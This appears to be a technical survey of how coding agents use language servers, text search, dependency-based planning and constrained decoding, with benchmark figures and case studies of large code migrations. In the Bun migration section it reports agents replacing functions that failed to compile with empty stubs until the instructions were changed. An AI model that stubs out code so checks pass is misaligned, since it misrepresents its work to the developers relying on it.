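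Starting a language server for every user has drawbacks. Anthropic warns that servers such as rust-analyzer and pyright can use a lot of memory on large projects, and advises users with memory problems to disable the plugin and rely on the built-in search. In a repository with several packages, a misconfigured server may also report valid imports as unresolved.

The language server is optional in Kiro, another coding agent, according to the *Code intelligence* page of its documentation. Kiro's built-in symbol search uses the parser tree-sitter, covers 18 languages and needs no installation. Finding references, jumping to a definition and renaming require a language server, which the user can add.

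OpenDev's standard tool set includes six language server tools. Two find symbols and references. The other four rename a symbol, replace a function's body while keeping its signature, and insert code before or after a symbol. OpenDev's developer first considered building the analysis on tree-sitter, but a parser can't resolve types or track references across files.

Agents without such tools can get them from an add-on. The best known may be Oraios' *Serena*, an open-source program that supports over 40 languages. It uses language servers by default, with a paid alternative based on the JetBrains editors. Serena also has a text search, which is typically off inside Claude Code or Codex because they already have one. It can rename symbols using language servers, but it needs the JetBrains version to move a function to another file.

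Serena connects to an agent through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that lets outside programs offer tools to a model. *FlowPlan* (2026) explains that the names, descriptions and input formats of MCP tools become part of the prompt on every call to the model, so they take up context even when the agent never uses the tools. In an early version of OpenDev, the descriptions of outside tools took up as much as 40% of the context before the user had typed anything. The current version loads a description only after the agent searches for a tool of that kind, which reduces the overhead to under 5%.

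### Text search and a language server compared

Xu found many tools and papers claiming that language servers save tokens, but almost no measurements of this, and set out to provide some. Xu gave the same Claude models the same tasks with four search setups: text search only, a language server only, both with a free choice between them, and both with an instruction to use the language server first. Xu also planned a fifth setup with a fixed map of the project's signatures, but it remains untested.

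The main measure is tokens to success, the average number of tokens used per successful run. It leaves out failed runs, so it means little without the success rate.

The samples are tiny, with five or six tasks of most kinds and two or three runs of each. Most tasks come from requests, a small Python library that the models probably saw in training. The results can suggest the direction of an effect, but the exact percentages would probably change with more tasks.

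#### Finding the file to change

The first test used six GitHub issues about requests, and the agent had to name the files that needed changing.

| Model | Tokens with text search | Tokens with a language server | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 920 | 971 | +6% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 606 | 1,319 | +118% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 11,911 | 8,799 | −26% |

An issue usually names the function at fault, so a text search leads almost directly to it. Opus needed about three searches per run and found the right files every time with either text search or the language server. Haiku, the weakest of the three models, took more than 13 turns per task and was sidetracked by irrelevant text matches, which it avoided when it used the language server.

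Opus succeeded in only 89% of its 18 runs when told to use the server first. Xu concludes that forcing an agent to use the tool backfires, but the evidence is weak. Two runs failed, and Opus mostly ignored the instruction, making 51 text searches and four server queries.

#### Listing call sites

In the second test, Opus had to list every call site of five functions. Precision is the share of listed sites that are correct, and recall is the share of correct sites that Opus listed. The F1 score combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

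| Tools | Precision | Recall | F1 | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text search | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.706 | 1,136 |
| Language server | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.778 | 1,347 |
| Both, free choice | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.706 | 1,354 |

When the agent used text search, about a quarter of the places it listed were wrong, including comments, strings and unrelated functions with the same name. With the language server, it listed no wrong places but used 19% more tokens, because the server returned only locations and the agent opened many files to see the calls.

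The perfect precision is less impressive than it looks because Xu took the correct answers from pyright, the same server that the agent was querying. An agent that copied the server's list could hardly list a wrong place. But an agent that used text search to find a real call that pyright can't resolve, such as call 5 in the shop, would lose points for it. Xu acknowledges that an answer key taken from one server misses whatever that server misses.

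The low recall is harder to explain. Xu attributes it to agents that stop before they have listed everything, which would explain why recall barely differs between tools. It could also come from the answer key, because a server's references include imports, and an agent asked for calls might reasonably leave those out.

#### Why ambiguous names favour the server

If the shop's function were called `parse`, a text search would also return every use of `JSON.parse` and `Date.parse`, along with any comment that contains the word. The language server would still return the same list because it follows declarations, so it should help most where a name has many meanings.

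Xu tested this with two TypeScript projects. In remeda, whose functions have distinctive names, text search already had perfect precision and the server added nothing. In hono, a web framework, Xu deliberately picked functions with names that also appear elsewhere. There, the server raised the average F1 from 0.451 to 0.697 and used 12% fewer tokens, since the agent no longer had to read through false matches. These are the six functions from hono:

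| Function | Precision with text search | F1 gained with the server |
|---|---|---|
| `decodeBase64` | 1.00 | 0.000 |
| `escapeToBuffer` | 0.84 | 0.080 |
| `getRuntimeKey` | 0.71 | 0.150 |
| `stream` | 0.25 | 0.428 |
| `html` | 0.18 | 0.265 |
| `parseAccept` | 0.07 | 0.550 |

Much of this pattern follows from the formula for F1, although Xu calls it the study's sharpest causal claim. Suppose that recall is two thirds with either tool and that the server makes precision perfect, giving an F1 of 0.80. A text search with a precision of 0.25 has an F1 of 0.36, so the server would raise F1 by 0.44, close to the 0.428 measured for `stream`. The experiment still shows how widely precision varies between names in one project. This is useful because an agent can run a quick text search to check whether a name is ambiguous before querying a server.

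#### Renaming across files

In the third test, the agent had to rename six helper functions, each used in two to six files. A rename counted as a success only if the package still loaded and a text search no longer found the old name.

| Tools | Successful renames | Share of files fully converted |
|---|---|---|
| Text search | 100% | 100% |
| Language server, bare locations | 67% | 93.0% |
| Language server, with source lines | 83% | 95.8% |

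According to the paper's abstract, the server with bare locations failed three-quarters of the renames, but the results table shows one third, which fits the account of the individual failures.

With two lines of code included on either side of each reference, the agent opened 3.2 files per task instead of 15.2, used 19% fewer tokens and completed more of the renames.

The language server still didn't match text search. Both versions of the server failed to rename `default_hooks` everywhere because one comment mentions the function, and a comment isn't a reference. One failed rename in six is 17%, so this comment can account for the whole remaining gap.

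The test was strict about outdated comments, which don't affect how a program runs. Its check for leftover names favoured text search, much as the answer key for call sites favoured the server. But the same limit applies to strings, such as the one in the shop's configuration file, and an outdated string can break a program. OpenDev's rename tool also leaves strings and comments unchanged.

In all these runs, the agent made the edits itself from a list of references. None used the server's rename operation, which computes in one step the edits for every location the server finds. The test therefore doesn't show how running that operation and then searching the text for the old name would compare.

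Xu also tested the agent on six real bug fixes that each changed a single file. The agent fixed 83% with text search and 58% with both tools. It failed because it wrote wrong code or made no edit, never because it missed a call site, so the choice of search tool may have had little effect on the failures.

### Larger studies of structural search

The larger 2026 studies mostly test code graphs, which store similar links between functions but don't need a running language server. Their results are also mixed.

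The most careful of these studies is *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents*, by Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026). They found that agents reread code in 64% to 92% of tasks, depending on the agent and model, and that this rereading made up 5% to 11% of the cost. They then tested agents with CodeGraph, a tool that returns whole functions and their dependencies, on 300 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and the newer SWE-bench Pro. They also ran the agents without the tool three times to measure how much costs vary by chance.

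CodeGraph did not reliably reduce how often files were reread, and in the worst case it raised the cost by 28%. Its long results used extra tokens, and it changed how Claude Code divided its work. Claude Code often sends a second agent to explore the code. That agent returns only a summary, so the main agent opens the same files again. Half of Claude Code's rereading came from this, and more precise search results don't prevent it. A short set of written instructions on avoiding waste worked better, cutting costs by 8% to 42%.

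*CodeCompass* (2026) reports that its graph tool helped most when the relevant file shared no obvious words with the request and could be found only by following dependencies. On these tasks, the agent scored 99.4% with the tool, 76.2% without it, and 78.2% with a ranked keyword search. On tasks where the wording did point to the right file, keyword search alone scored 100%.

*Codebase-Memory* (2026) compared an agent that queried a graph of relationships in the code with one that explored files. The agent with the graph used a tenth of the tokens and fewer than half the tool calls, and it was better at ranking callers and tracing chains of dependencies. The agent that explored files did better on questions that required the full source or every match of a pattern, because the graph doesn't contain the code itself.

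Evidence on actual language servers at this scale is scarcer. Oraios, which makes Serena, had agents carry out about 20 routine tasks and then judge the tools themselves. It reports that the agents valued Serena most for refactoring across files and somewhat for navigation, but preferred their built-in tools for small edits. A model's opinion of a tool is weak evidence, especially when the toolmaker writes the questions. But the agents also reported that text search remained better for finding everywhere a name is "mentioned", a weakness in Serena that fits Xu's renames.

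### Getting the agent to use the server

Agents often ignore a language server when they have one. In Xu's first test, models that were free to choose used it for 0% to 6% of their searches. Haiku used it for only 6%, even though doing so would have saved a quarter of its tokens. Lin and colleagues saw a similar pattern with a call-graph tool in a pilot on 20 tasks, so they put their links into comments.

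Training is the most likely reason agents favor text search over a language server. Their training data contains many examples of people running `grep` in a terminal and almost none of people typing language server requests by hand. Text search also works in any project without setup and returns results immediately. Xu lists these explanations but doesn't test them separately.

How often the models use the server depends on the task. When the same models had to list call sites, they used it for 45% to 57% of their searches without being prompted to. Xu takes this as a sign that they have some ability to choose the server when it suits the task. Even so, Opus's precision was no better than with text search alone. An agent that combines the server's results with text search results, without checking where they differ, reintroduces the text search's false matches.

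*CodeCompass* found a less sensible pattern, in which agents used the graph tool in 42% of all runs but never on one group of tasks that the researchers had designed around the structure of the code. Changing the prompt greatly affected how often agents used it. *On Accelerating Grounded Code Development for Research* recommends explicitly telling agents to use the language server for definitions and references, and text search for broad patterns or when the server isn't available. But Xu's agent ignored an instruction like this, so the approach won't always work, and training may be a more lasting remedy.

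### Missing references and wrong positions

A language server can also return wrong results, and these are easy to miss because they look like correct ones.

#### An unfinished index

Xu asked pyright for the references to one function immediately after starting the server, and got only the function's own definition. Waiting 40 seconds didn't help, because pyright resolves files only when something opens them. After Xu's software opened every source file, the same query returned 14 references. This preparation took about 15 seconds per task for a small library of 19 files. A TypeScript server also returned a single reference for a function used in 108 files, until it finished indexing about 10 seconds later.

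An agent that received the first result would conclude that nothing calls the function and that the function is safe to change or delete. The response contains no warning. Serena reduces the risk by waiting for some servers to finish loading before it requests references. Users can also build an index in advance. Oraios' *The Project Workflow* recommends this for larger projects and says one run is enough because Serena updates the index whenever files change.

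#### An incomplete analysis

Servers for the same language can differ widely in how many references they find. Xu began with a Python server based on the analysis library jedi, which found 5 of the 15 references to one function. Pyright found 14. Xu switched to pyright partway through the study because an agent given only a third of the references will fail a rename, however well the tool presents them.

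The quality of the result also depends on the code. For languages without static types, Oraios advises users to add type annotations, which give the server more information.

#### Changes the server hasn't seen

The server works from its own copy of each open file, so the agent's software has to report every edit. This is simple when the agent edits through the same tool that runs the server, but harder when the agent changes files with a shell command or a person edits the project at the same time. Glama's *restart_language_server*, a directory entry for a modified version of Serena, describes a tool that restarts the server after outside edits have left it out of date and further edits have started to fail.

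OpenDev caches server responses together with a hash of the file, a short code computed from its contents. If the hash hasn't changed, OpenDev can reuse the cached response. That is safe for a list of the functions in a file, but it wouldn't be for a list of references, because somebody can add a call to `parsePrice` in a new file without changing `price.ts`.

#### Miscounted positions

Position errors are common because programs count positions differently. The protocol counts lines from zero, while *LSP*, the manual page for another agent's language server tool, specifies that the model should count from one. Character positions are more error-prone because the protocol counts UTF-16 units by default, while many tools count UTF-8 bytes. A euro sign takes one UTF-16 unit but three UTF-8 bytes, so each one on a line shifts every later position by two, and a few can move a query from one symbol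 to the next.

Zhang's Lanser-CLI, a command-line tool that connects agents to language servers, deals with both edits and miscounting. An agent can refer to code by its full name, its place in the syntax tree or a short snippet, and these references usually still work after an edit elsewhere in the file. If the target has moved, the tool looks for candidates and scores them. Half the score depends on whether a candidate is the same kind of syntax element, and the rest on its module, its wording and its distance from the old position. The tool accepts the best candidate automatically only if its score is high enough and clearly higher than the runner-up's. Otherwise, it returns the top candidates and won't edit anything without confirmation.

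It also lists the changes a rename would make before writing them, so the agent can check them. This helps the agent catch a rename of the wrong symbol, but not a missed reference, because the list wouldn't include it.

### Which tool to use

The evidence supports text search as the default, with the language server for questions about what a name refers to.

| Task | Tool |
|---|---|
| Find the code for an issue that names a function | Text search |
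| Find callers of a function with a common name | Language server, with source lines in the results |
| Find callers of a function with a distinctive name | Text search, then the server for aliases |
| Find a file connected only through dependencies | Language server or code graph |
| Rename a symbol | The server's rename, then a text search for the old name |
| Find uses in configuration files, strings or untyped code | Text search |

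Running both the text search and the server query and comparing the lists is worthwhile for a change like the one to `parsePrice`, where a missed call can crash the program. The text search is quick and shows how ambiguous the name is. Places that only the server found are probably aliases, like call 3. Places that only the text search found need checking, because they may be harmless comments or, like call 5 and the configuration file, real uses that the server can't detect. If the server returns only the declaration while the text search finds calls in several files, the index probably isn't ready, and the agent should query again before it changes anything.

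## Planning a change that affects many files

A change like the one to `parsePrice` requires more than a list of call sites, because each repair can affect more code. If the agent repairs `readLimit` by letting it return `null` too, it also has to check every function that calls `readLimit`. A planner keeps a list of these obligations, the places the agent still has to check or edit, and puts them in a workable order.

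### From one edit to an ordered plan

The planner starts from a dependency graph, which is a call graph with more kinds of links. Its nodes are pieces of code, such as functions, classes or whole files. A link shows that one piece calls, imports, inherits from or otherwise relies on another.

The agent normally edits a piece of code before the code that relies on it. A change to one function starts there and spreads to its callers, stopping where an edit no longer affects anything else. A migration, which moves a whole project to a new language or library, starts with the files that don't rely on any unconverted file. In the shop, `price.ts` and `tax.ts` would come first, followed by `cart.ts`, `invoice.ts` and `budget.ts`. This order lets the agent compile and test each piece as soon as it is finished.

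Two files that import each other can't be ordered by dependency. *DepWareTrans* (2026), a system for translating repositories, treats all the files in an import cycle as one unit. The graph of units then has no cycles, so the system can translate them in batches, each after the units it depends on.

### How CodePlan works

Bairi, Sonwane and colleagues (2023), in *CodePlan*, turned this idea into an algorithm. It takes a repository, a language model, one or more seed edits (the changes that start the process) and a final check, such as a build or a type checker. It then works as follows:

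1. CodePlan builds the dependency graph and adds each seed edit to the plan as a pending item.
2. It picks a pending item and writes a prompt. The prompt contains the code to edit, related code, the earlier edits that led to this item, and the link between them, such as "A calls B".
3. The model returns the edited code or replies that no change is needed.
4. CodePlan merges the edit, compares the code before and after to classify the change, and updates the part of the graph around it. This is the incremental dependency analysis, which avoids analysing the whole repository again.
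5. A may-impact analysis finds the code that the edit could affect, and CodePlan adds it to the plan.
6. When nothing is pending, CodePlan runs the final check. Any errors become the seed edits of another round.

The may-impact analysis is a table of rules. These are the main ones for edits to existing code:

| What the edit changed | Code that may need a change |
|---|---|
| A method's signature | Its callers, the methods that override it and any method it overrides |
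| A method's body | Its callers, if the edit affects an object they can reach |
| A field of a class | Code that uses the field, the class's constructors, and its parent and child classes |
| An import | The statements that use it |

The rules include too much on purpose. They select code that might need a change, and the model decides whether it does.

CodePlan also keeps some links that no longer exist in the code. Suppose the seed edit renames `parsePrice` to `readPrice`. A fresh analysis would find no callers of `readPrice`, because `lineTotal` still uses the old name. CodePlan therefore keeps the link from `lineTotal` until the model has edited that function.

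### The plan for `parsePrice`

CodePlan supports C# and Python, but its rules would work in much the same way for the shop. The seed edit gives `parsePrice` its new return type and body. One possible run looks like this:

| Edit | Kind of change | Added to the plan |
|---|---|---|
| `parsePrice` returns `number \| null` | Signature | `lineTotal`, `withTax`, `invoiceLine`, `readLimit` |
| `lineTotal` throws an error on `null` | Body | Nothing |
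| `withTax` treats `null` as 0 | Body | Nothing |
| `invoiceLine` prints "price unavailable" | Body | Nothing |
| `readLimit` returns `number \| null` | Signature | Any callers of `readLimit` |

The last row shows that a plan can include code missing from a list of references. The callers of `readLimit` don't contain the name `parsePrice`, so neither a text search nor a reference query for it would return them.

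The plan does not cover call 5 or the configuration file, and the final type check does not flag either one, so both are still unexamined when the run ends.

The example edits are also inconsistent, since `lineTotal` rejects an unreadable price and `withTax` treats it as zero. CodePlan's prompt for a function includes only the edits on the path from the seed to that function. The edit to `lineTotal` isn't on the path to `withTax`, so the developer would have to tell the model to treat both alike. The new error in `lineTotal` could also crash a page that calls it. CodePlan's rule for body edits covers objects that the callers can reach, so read strictly, it adds nothing to the plan here.

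Some dependencies are too fine-grained to capture as links between functions. *EA-Graph* (2026) points out that graphs like CodePlan's can represent a lookup table but not its individual entries. If someone changes one tax rate in a table, the graph can't distinguish the code that reads that rate from the code that reads the others.

### Planning against chasing errors

Bairi and colleagues compared CodePlan with a simpler method that makes the seed edit, runs the build or type checker, and has the model fix the reported errors. Both methods used gpt-4-32k and the same kind of context in the prompt. They differed in how they found the next place to edit.

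The test covered six repositories. Two were private C# projects moving to a new logging library, and a third, public one was moving between test frameworks. The other three were public Python projects in which a developer's first edit had led to others. The researchers counted the blocks of code that the developers had changed and each method had missed:

| Repository | Blocks to change | Missed by CodePlan | Missed by chasing errors |
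|---|---|---|---|
| C#, logging 1 | 151 | 0 | 69 |
| C#, logging 2 | 438 | 0 | 101 |
| C#, test framework | 58 | 0 | 6 |
| Python 1 | 10 | 2 | 5 |
| Python 2 | 4 | 0 | 3 |
| Python 3 | 11 | 0 | 10 |

With CodePlan, five of the six repositories passed the validity check, which required them to build or type-check without errors and contain the right edits. None passed with the simpler method. The two logging projects needed a second round because the model's first attempts left four build errors in one and six in the other. A stricter setting of the Python type checker helped the simpler method on only the first of the three Python projects, where it then missed as few blocks as CodePlan.

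#### Why errors are a poor guide

Type checkers miss many of the places that need editing. In the second Python project, a function had always loaded a file called `all_in_one.pt`. The seed edit let callers choose the file and made `None` the default. Existing calls still passed the type checker, but the file name was now `None`. In the third, a function began to read a new key from a dictionary that its callers passed in. The type checker reported no error for callers that left the key out. In the shop, a version of `parsePrice` that returned cents instead of dollars would have the same return type but make every total a hundred times too high.

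An error can also point to the wrong place. Suppose the seed edit changes a method that overrides one in a parent class. The compiler reports that the edited method doesn't match the parent's version, and the easiest way to remove the error is to undo the edit. CodePlan records which edit came first, so it prompts the model to change the parent class instead.

A compiler may also report some errors only after others are fixed, so an agent that works through the errors can't tell from the first list how large the job is.

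#### How far the result carries

This result comes from a 2023 model tested on six repositories. The researchers picked out the seed edits by hand and standardized the coding style in both the original and the finished code, which made exact matches easier. The simpler method had no way to search for callers. A current agent would probably look for them after changing a function, even without a planner, so the gap between the methods may be much smaller now.

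The context in the prompts also mattered. When the researchers removed the related code and earlier edits from the prompts on the first logging project, CodePlan missed 39 blocks in the first round. After two more rounds, it had still missed 30 blocks, changed 54 others unnecessarily and left 69 build errors. CodePlan had often directed the model to the right function, but the model couldn't identify why the function needed a change.

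Later systems have adopted parts of the design. The survey *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) lists CodePlan among methods that base an agent's plan on an explicit structure, and describes a successor that adds a second graph for the requirements. CodeGraph, the search tool that Hu and colleagues tested, offers may-impact analysis as a query. An agent can ask for everything that depends on a function, or for the tests that cover a file, and then does the planning itself. CodeGraph refreshes its index after each edit.

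That arrangement brings back the risk of outdated facts. *Revision-Consistent Code Context for Agents That Edit Their Environment* (2026) examines one form of this problem, in which a tool may combine the current text of a file with links from an index built before the last edit, so one response mixes two versions of the project. Benchmarks that check only the final state miss this because the index has been updated by then.

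### Recent large migrations

The systems in this group change nearly every file, so the checks and the order of the work matter more than finding the affected code. They also use far better models than CodePlan did.

#### ReCodeAgent

Ibrahimzada, Kroening and colleagues (2026), in *RECODEAGENT*, translate whole repositories from one programming language to another. Four agents divide the work:

- The analyser studies the project and picks equivalent libraries in the new language.
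- The planner lists every function, fixes its new name, creates files with empty functions, and writes a plan in which each module comes after those it depends on.
- The translator fills in the functions and translates the tests.
- The validator runs the tests, writes new ones for functions that no test reaches, and sends failures back to the translator, for up to five rounds.

All of them can use a language server to find definitions and references, read documentation and diagnostics, apply a batch of edits, and rename a symbol. A separate tool uses a parser to list the contents of each file.

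The researchers used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to translate 118 projects with about 230,000 lines in total. The translations passed 86.5% of the developers' tests, which the agents had not been shown, compared with 25.7% for four earlier systems running the same model. Part of the gap arises because one fault can stop a whole group of tests from running. When the researchers checked functions one at a time, which they could do for three language pairs, the figures were 97.8% and 66.9%. Translating a project took 57 minutes and cost $15.30 on average. The researchers ran each experiment once, and many of the projects were probably in the model's training data.

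Removing the planner lowered the share of tests passed by 25.3 percentage points, and removing the validator lowered it by 30.3. The researchers removed whole agents, never just the analysis tools, so the results don't show whether static analysis caused these large effects. The agents rarely used the language server. They looked up definitions about 40 times and documentation about 150 times, but read files, edited files and ran shell commands about 15,000 times each.

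#### TensorFlow to JAX at Google

Google relies more heavily on static analysis to move its machine learning models from TensorFlow, an older software framework, to JAX. *A Multi-agent AI System for Deep Learning Model Migration* (Nikolov, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes a planner that gets dependencies from Kythe, a tool that takes cross-references from the compiler. A language model drafts a plan from the main file and lists the dependencies it still needs to read. The planner adds those files and repeats the process. Each step in the finished plan specifies the files to read and write, the steps it depends on, and a condition for completion. A second agent groups the steps, and a third writes, builds and tests the code.

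The team tested the system on six models from YouTube. A language model scored each result against a human-written checklist. The full system's results met an average of 78% of the items, compared with 36% for a single agent with the same written guidance. The difference was greatest on the largest model, where the scores were 65% and 14%. However, the checklist mainly measures whether anything is missing, not whether the code is correct. The full system also took three to five times as long. The comparison doesn't show how much Kythe contributed, because the single agent also lacked the planner and the agent that groups steps.

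For two other models, the team compared the hours of expert work. One took about 16 hours by hand and 2 hours with the system, including review and repairs. The other took 32 hours by hand and 5 hours with the system.

#### Bun's move from Zig to Rust

*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes a successful 2026 migration that did rely on fixing errors as they appeared. Bun is a widely used program for running JavaScript. Sumner, its creator, works for Anthropic, which owns Bun, and used an early version of Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5.

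The agents first wrote a guide for translating Zig into Rust and tried it on three files. They then translated all 1,448 files without compiling any of them. Sumner wanted to divide the Rust code into about 100 packages, but Rust doesn't allow packages to depend on each other in a cycle, so agents worked out where to move the code that caused cycles. This exposed about 16,000 compiler errors. A script grouped the errors by package and file, and 64 agents worked through them in teams of four. In each team, one agent fixed the errors, two reviewed the fixes and one applied the corrections.

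The whole job took 11 days and cost about $165,000 at public prices. Before the merge, the new version passed all of Bun's existing tests, which contain over a million checks.

This doesn't refute the argument for planning. Every file had to change, so there were no hidden call sites to discover, and Rust's compiler rejects many faults that a Python type checker would let through. The errors also misled some agents, which replaced functions that didn't compile with empty ones until Sumner changed the instructions.

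Compiler errors don't reveal the kind of faults that remained. Sumner reports 19 regressions, all since fixed, and most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. For example, one line updated a list inside an assertion, a check that the programmer expects always to succeed. Zig runs the code inside the assertion in every build, but Rust's release builds leave out the Rust version of the assertion, so they skipped the update.

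Anthropic (2026) draws general advice from this migration and a second one, from Python to TypeScript. It recommends producing the dependency map with a script rather than a model. Agents can run the TypeScript compiler after each piece of work because it takes seconds, but the Rust compiler takes minutes, so it is better to run it once for all the agents. If the same mistake appears in many files, the developer should correct the translation guide and regenerate those files instead of patching each one.

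### Three ways to carry out the plan

A plan says where to make changes and in what order, but an agent can make them in different ways. The model can edit each place itself, call the language server's rename command, or write a program that rewrites the code. The best choice depends on how much the places differ:

| Change to the shop | Safest way | Check afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Decide what each caller does with `null` | The model edits each call | Type checker, and tests with unreadable prices |
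| Rename `parsePrice` | The rename command | Text search for the old name |
| Replace an outdated call that appears in the same form in 500 files | A rewriting program | Sample of the changes, then build and tests |

#### Editing each place

Only the first way lets the model decide separately what to do at each place. An unreadable price should probably stop a sale, but a short message may be enough on an invoice preview, and no fixed rule could make that distinction from the code.

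When a change affects many files, each edit is another chance to make a mistake or skip something. In *What a diff makes*, Rosenfeld, Kerr and Lundin (2025) used models to update a program for a new version of a library. A single run identified 65% of the required changes, and several runs together identified 80%. The models got 47% of the changes exactly right. Newer models should do better, but a plan that lists each place that needs editing as a separate item still helps prevent omissions.

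The editing tool can prevent some errors. *CODESTRUCT* (2026) has the agent name a function, class or method and then applies the edit to the syntax tree, so the result is always valid syntax. The edited code can still contain type errors or behave incorrectly.

#### Using the rename command

A rename requires no judgement once someone has chosen the new name, so the rename command is safer than dozens of edits by a model. A text search afterwards is still essential, because the references a language server finds don't include comments and strings, as in Xu's renames.

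The rename command's main limitation is that it can only rename. The Language Server Protocol has a dedicated request for renaming, but the other automated refactorings vary by server, and none of them can determine how a caller should handle `null`.

#### Writing a program that rewrites the code

For a repetitive change, the model can write a rule once and let an ordinary program apply it. *Code Transformation Rule Synthesis using LLMs* (2026) gives the economic argument. If the same change occurs in hundreds of places, a model has to process every one of them, whereas a rule costs the same to write however often it applies. This rule is for ast-grep, a tool that matches patterns in the syntax tree:

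```yaml
id: handle-missing-price
language: TypeScript
rule:
  pattern: parsePrice($TEXT)
fix: parsePrice($TEXT) ?? 0
```

The rule changes calls 1, 2 and 4 and ignores comments and strings. It misses call 3, which uses the alias, but the type checker reports that call, so the agent can repair it separately. Neither the rule nor the type checker catches call 5.

The example also shows the danger, because the rule adds `?? 0` everywhere at once, and `?? 0` makes goods free whenever a price is unreadable. But a reviewer has only one line to judge, and can fix every place by correcting that line and starting again from the original code. The original code is needed because a second run on the changed code would add `?? 0` again.

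Models don't yet reliably write scripts that change many files. *SPELL* (2026) has a model produce examples of a migration from one library to another, tests the examples, and turns them into a reusable script. It reports that 61.6% of scripts were correct at the first attempt. A script therefore needs a trial on a few files before it runs on all of them.

Experience at Bloomberg suggests that giving the model a smaller role can help a large migration. *Hybrid LLM–Deterministic Pipelines for Enterprise-Scale Code Migration at Bloomberg* (Corchero, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes two campaigns that sent proposed changes to the teams that owned the code. In one, a model rewrote the packaging of Python programs directly, and the teams had merged 10.5% of 294 proposals by the end of June. In the other, a model only extracted facts from old C++ build files, such as the list of libraries,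 and fixed templates wrote the new files. The teams merged 34.2% of the 2,039 proposals in that campaign. A mistake in a template needed only one correction for all the projects.

The templates explain only part of the difference. The C++ projects were also more alike, and the system could compile and test each one before proposing a change. Most proposals in both campaigns were neither merged nor rejected, which reflects the teams' priorities more than the code.

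The Python campaign also needed facts that no analysis of the source could provide. An import in the code may never run, and different groups of servers had different versions of the same library. Corchero and colleagues therefore added records of which modules the programs had loaded in production. They consider these records essential but haven't measured their effect.

They also found that for groups of about 20 or fewer similar repositories, writing special instructions and checks took more work than it saved. For these groups, the model produced a first draft from a general prompt, and the owners finished it by hand.

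## Blocking ill-typed code as the model writes it

Even with a good plan, a model can write a line that doesn't compile. Constrained decoding tries to prevent this by removing, at each step of generation, the tokens that would break a rule. AI companies already use it to guarantee that a model's output is valid JSON. For programming languages, the evidence conflicts. One team found that enforcing TypeScript's types more than halved compile errors, and another found that the same method made the same models solve fewer problems.

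### The decoding loop

In constrained decoding, the software checks each token before appending it to the code. This is a simplified version of the loop that Mündler, He and colleagues (2025) give in *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models*:

```text
code = ""
repeat:
    scores = model(prompt + code)
    repeat:
        token = draw from softmax(scores)
        if token is the end marker:
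            if code is a valid program: return code
        else if code + token can still become a valid program:
            code = code + token
            leave the inner loop
        scores[token] = -infinity
```

After a rejection, the software draws again from the same scores, so it doesn't have to run the model a second time.

The difficult step is testing whether the code can still become a valid program. An ordinary type checker can't do this, because it judges finished programs. Here are three moments in the repair of the shop's `cart.ts`:

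| Code so far | Type checker | Can it still become valid? |
|---|---|---|
| `return addTax(` | Error | Yes |
| `const unit: number = parsePrice(text)` | Error | Yes, for example with `?? 0` |
| `const unit: number = parsePrice(text);` | Error | No |

The loop should reject only the semicolon in the last row. If it used a type checker as its test, it would reject nearly every token, including the correct ones.

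The loop therefore needs a prefix checker, which judges whether unfinished code can still become a valid program. If L is the set of valid programs, the checker tests whether the code so far belongs to the set {s | s + s′ ∈ L for some text s′}. There are infinitely many possible endings s′, and for languages with rich type systems no algorithm can always decide correctly whether one of them works. A practical prefix checker for such a language must sometimes accept code that no ending can make valid, or reject code that some ending could.

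### Monitor-guided decoding

Agrawal and colleagues avoided most of this difficulty by checking only the name that follows a dot. Language servers can already list the valid names there, because editors show them in a menu.

Monitor-guided decoding adds a small program, the monitor, between the model and the language server. In the earlier `ServerNode.Builder` example, where the models made up the names `host` and `port`, it works in four steps:

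1. **Trigger.** The monitor does nothing until the code ends with a dot.
2. **Query.** The language server works out the type of the expression before the dot and returns the names of its members, including `withIp`, `withPort` and `newServerNode`.
3. **Mask.** The monitor compares every token in the model's vocabulary with these names. It leaves the score of a token unchanged if the token could begin one of them. It gives every other token, including `host`, a large negative score, which the softmax function turns into a probability of almost zero.
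4. **Update.** The model draws the token `with`. The monitor drops `newServerNode` from its list and shortens `withIp` and `withPort` to `Ip` and `Port`. After the model draws `Ip`, the name is complete, so the next token has to start with a character that ends a name, such as an opening bracket. The monitor then waits for the next dot.

The update step is necessary because many names are several tokens long. Models also made the most mistakes on these names, and the monitor helped most with them.

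The researchers tested the method on 1,420 methods from 100 Java repositories, all published after the models' training data ended. The model had to finish each method from a point just after a dot, and the researchers then built the whole project with the new code. These are the shares of tasks in which at least one of six attempts compiled:

| Model | Without the monitor | With the monitor |
|---|---|---|
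| CodeGen, 350 million parameters | 52.4% | 65.4% |
| SantaCoder, 1.1 billion | 60.0% | 73.0% |
| SantaCoder, with type definitions in the prompt | 64.6% | 75.0% |
| text-davinci-003, 175 billion | 62.7% | 74.3% |

Adding type definitions to the prompt and blocking wrong names each helped, and combining them helped most. The smallest model with the monitor beat the largest one without it. All these models are from 2023 or earlier, so the percentages are out of date.

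Correctness probably improved much less than the compilation rate. The researchers didn't run tests, but they measured how much of the sequence of names in each completion matched the original code. For SantaCoder, the match rose only from 38.1% to 40.7%. A valid name can still be the wrong one, and a call to the right method can have the wrong arguments. In a variant of the `ServerNode` example, the monitor led the model to the real method `withIpPort`, which takes two arguments, but the model supplied only one.

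A second monitor, which counted arguments, fixed this. Agrawal and colleagues also built monitors for creating objects, for the branches of a `switch` statement, and for the order in which a program may call certain functions, but they tested these on only ten examples. Each new kind of error needs its own trigger and query. In the shop, for example, a monitor triggered by dots couldn't prevent the error at call 1, because that line has no dot.

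### Type-constrained decoding

Mündler and colleagues instead built a prefix checker for a large part of TypeScript's type system. Their main example is this unfinished function, which should report whether a text contains a whole number:

```ts
function is_int(text: string): boolean {
  const num = Number(text);
  return !isNaN(num) && parseInt(num
```

The function `parseInt` takes a string, but `num` is a number. The prefix checker therefore rejects four of these five continuations:

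| Next text | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| `;` | Rejected | It breaks the syntax |
| `ber` | Rejected | It makes the name `number`, which the program hasn't declared |
| `()` | Rejected | A program can't call a number as a function |
| `, 10)` | Rejected | `parseInt` would receive a number |
| `.toString()` | Accepted | It turns the number into a string |

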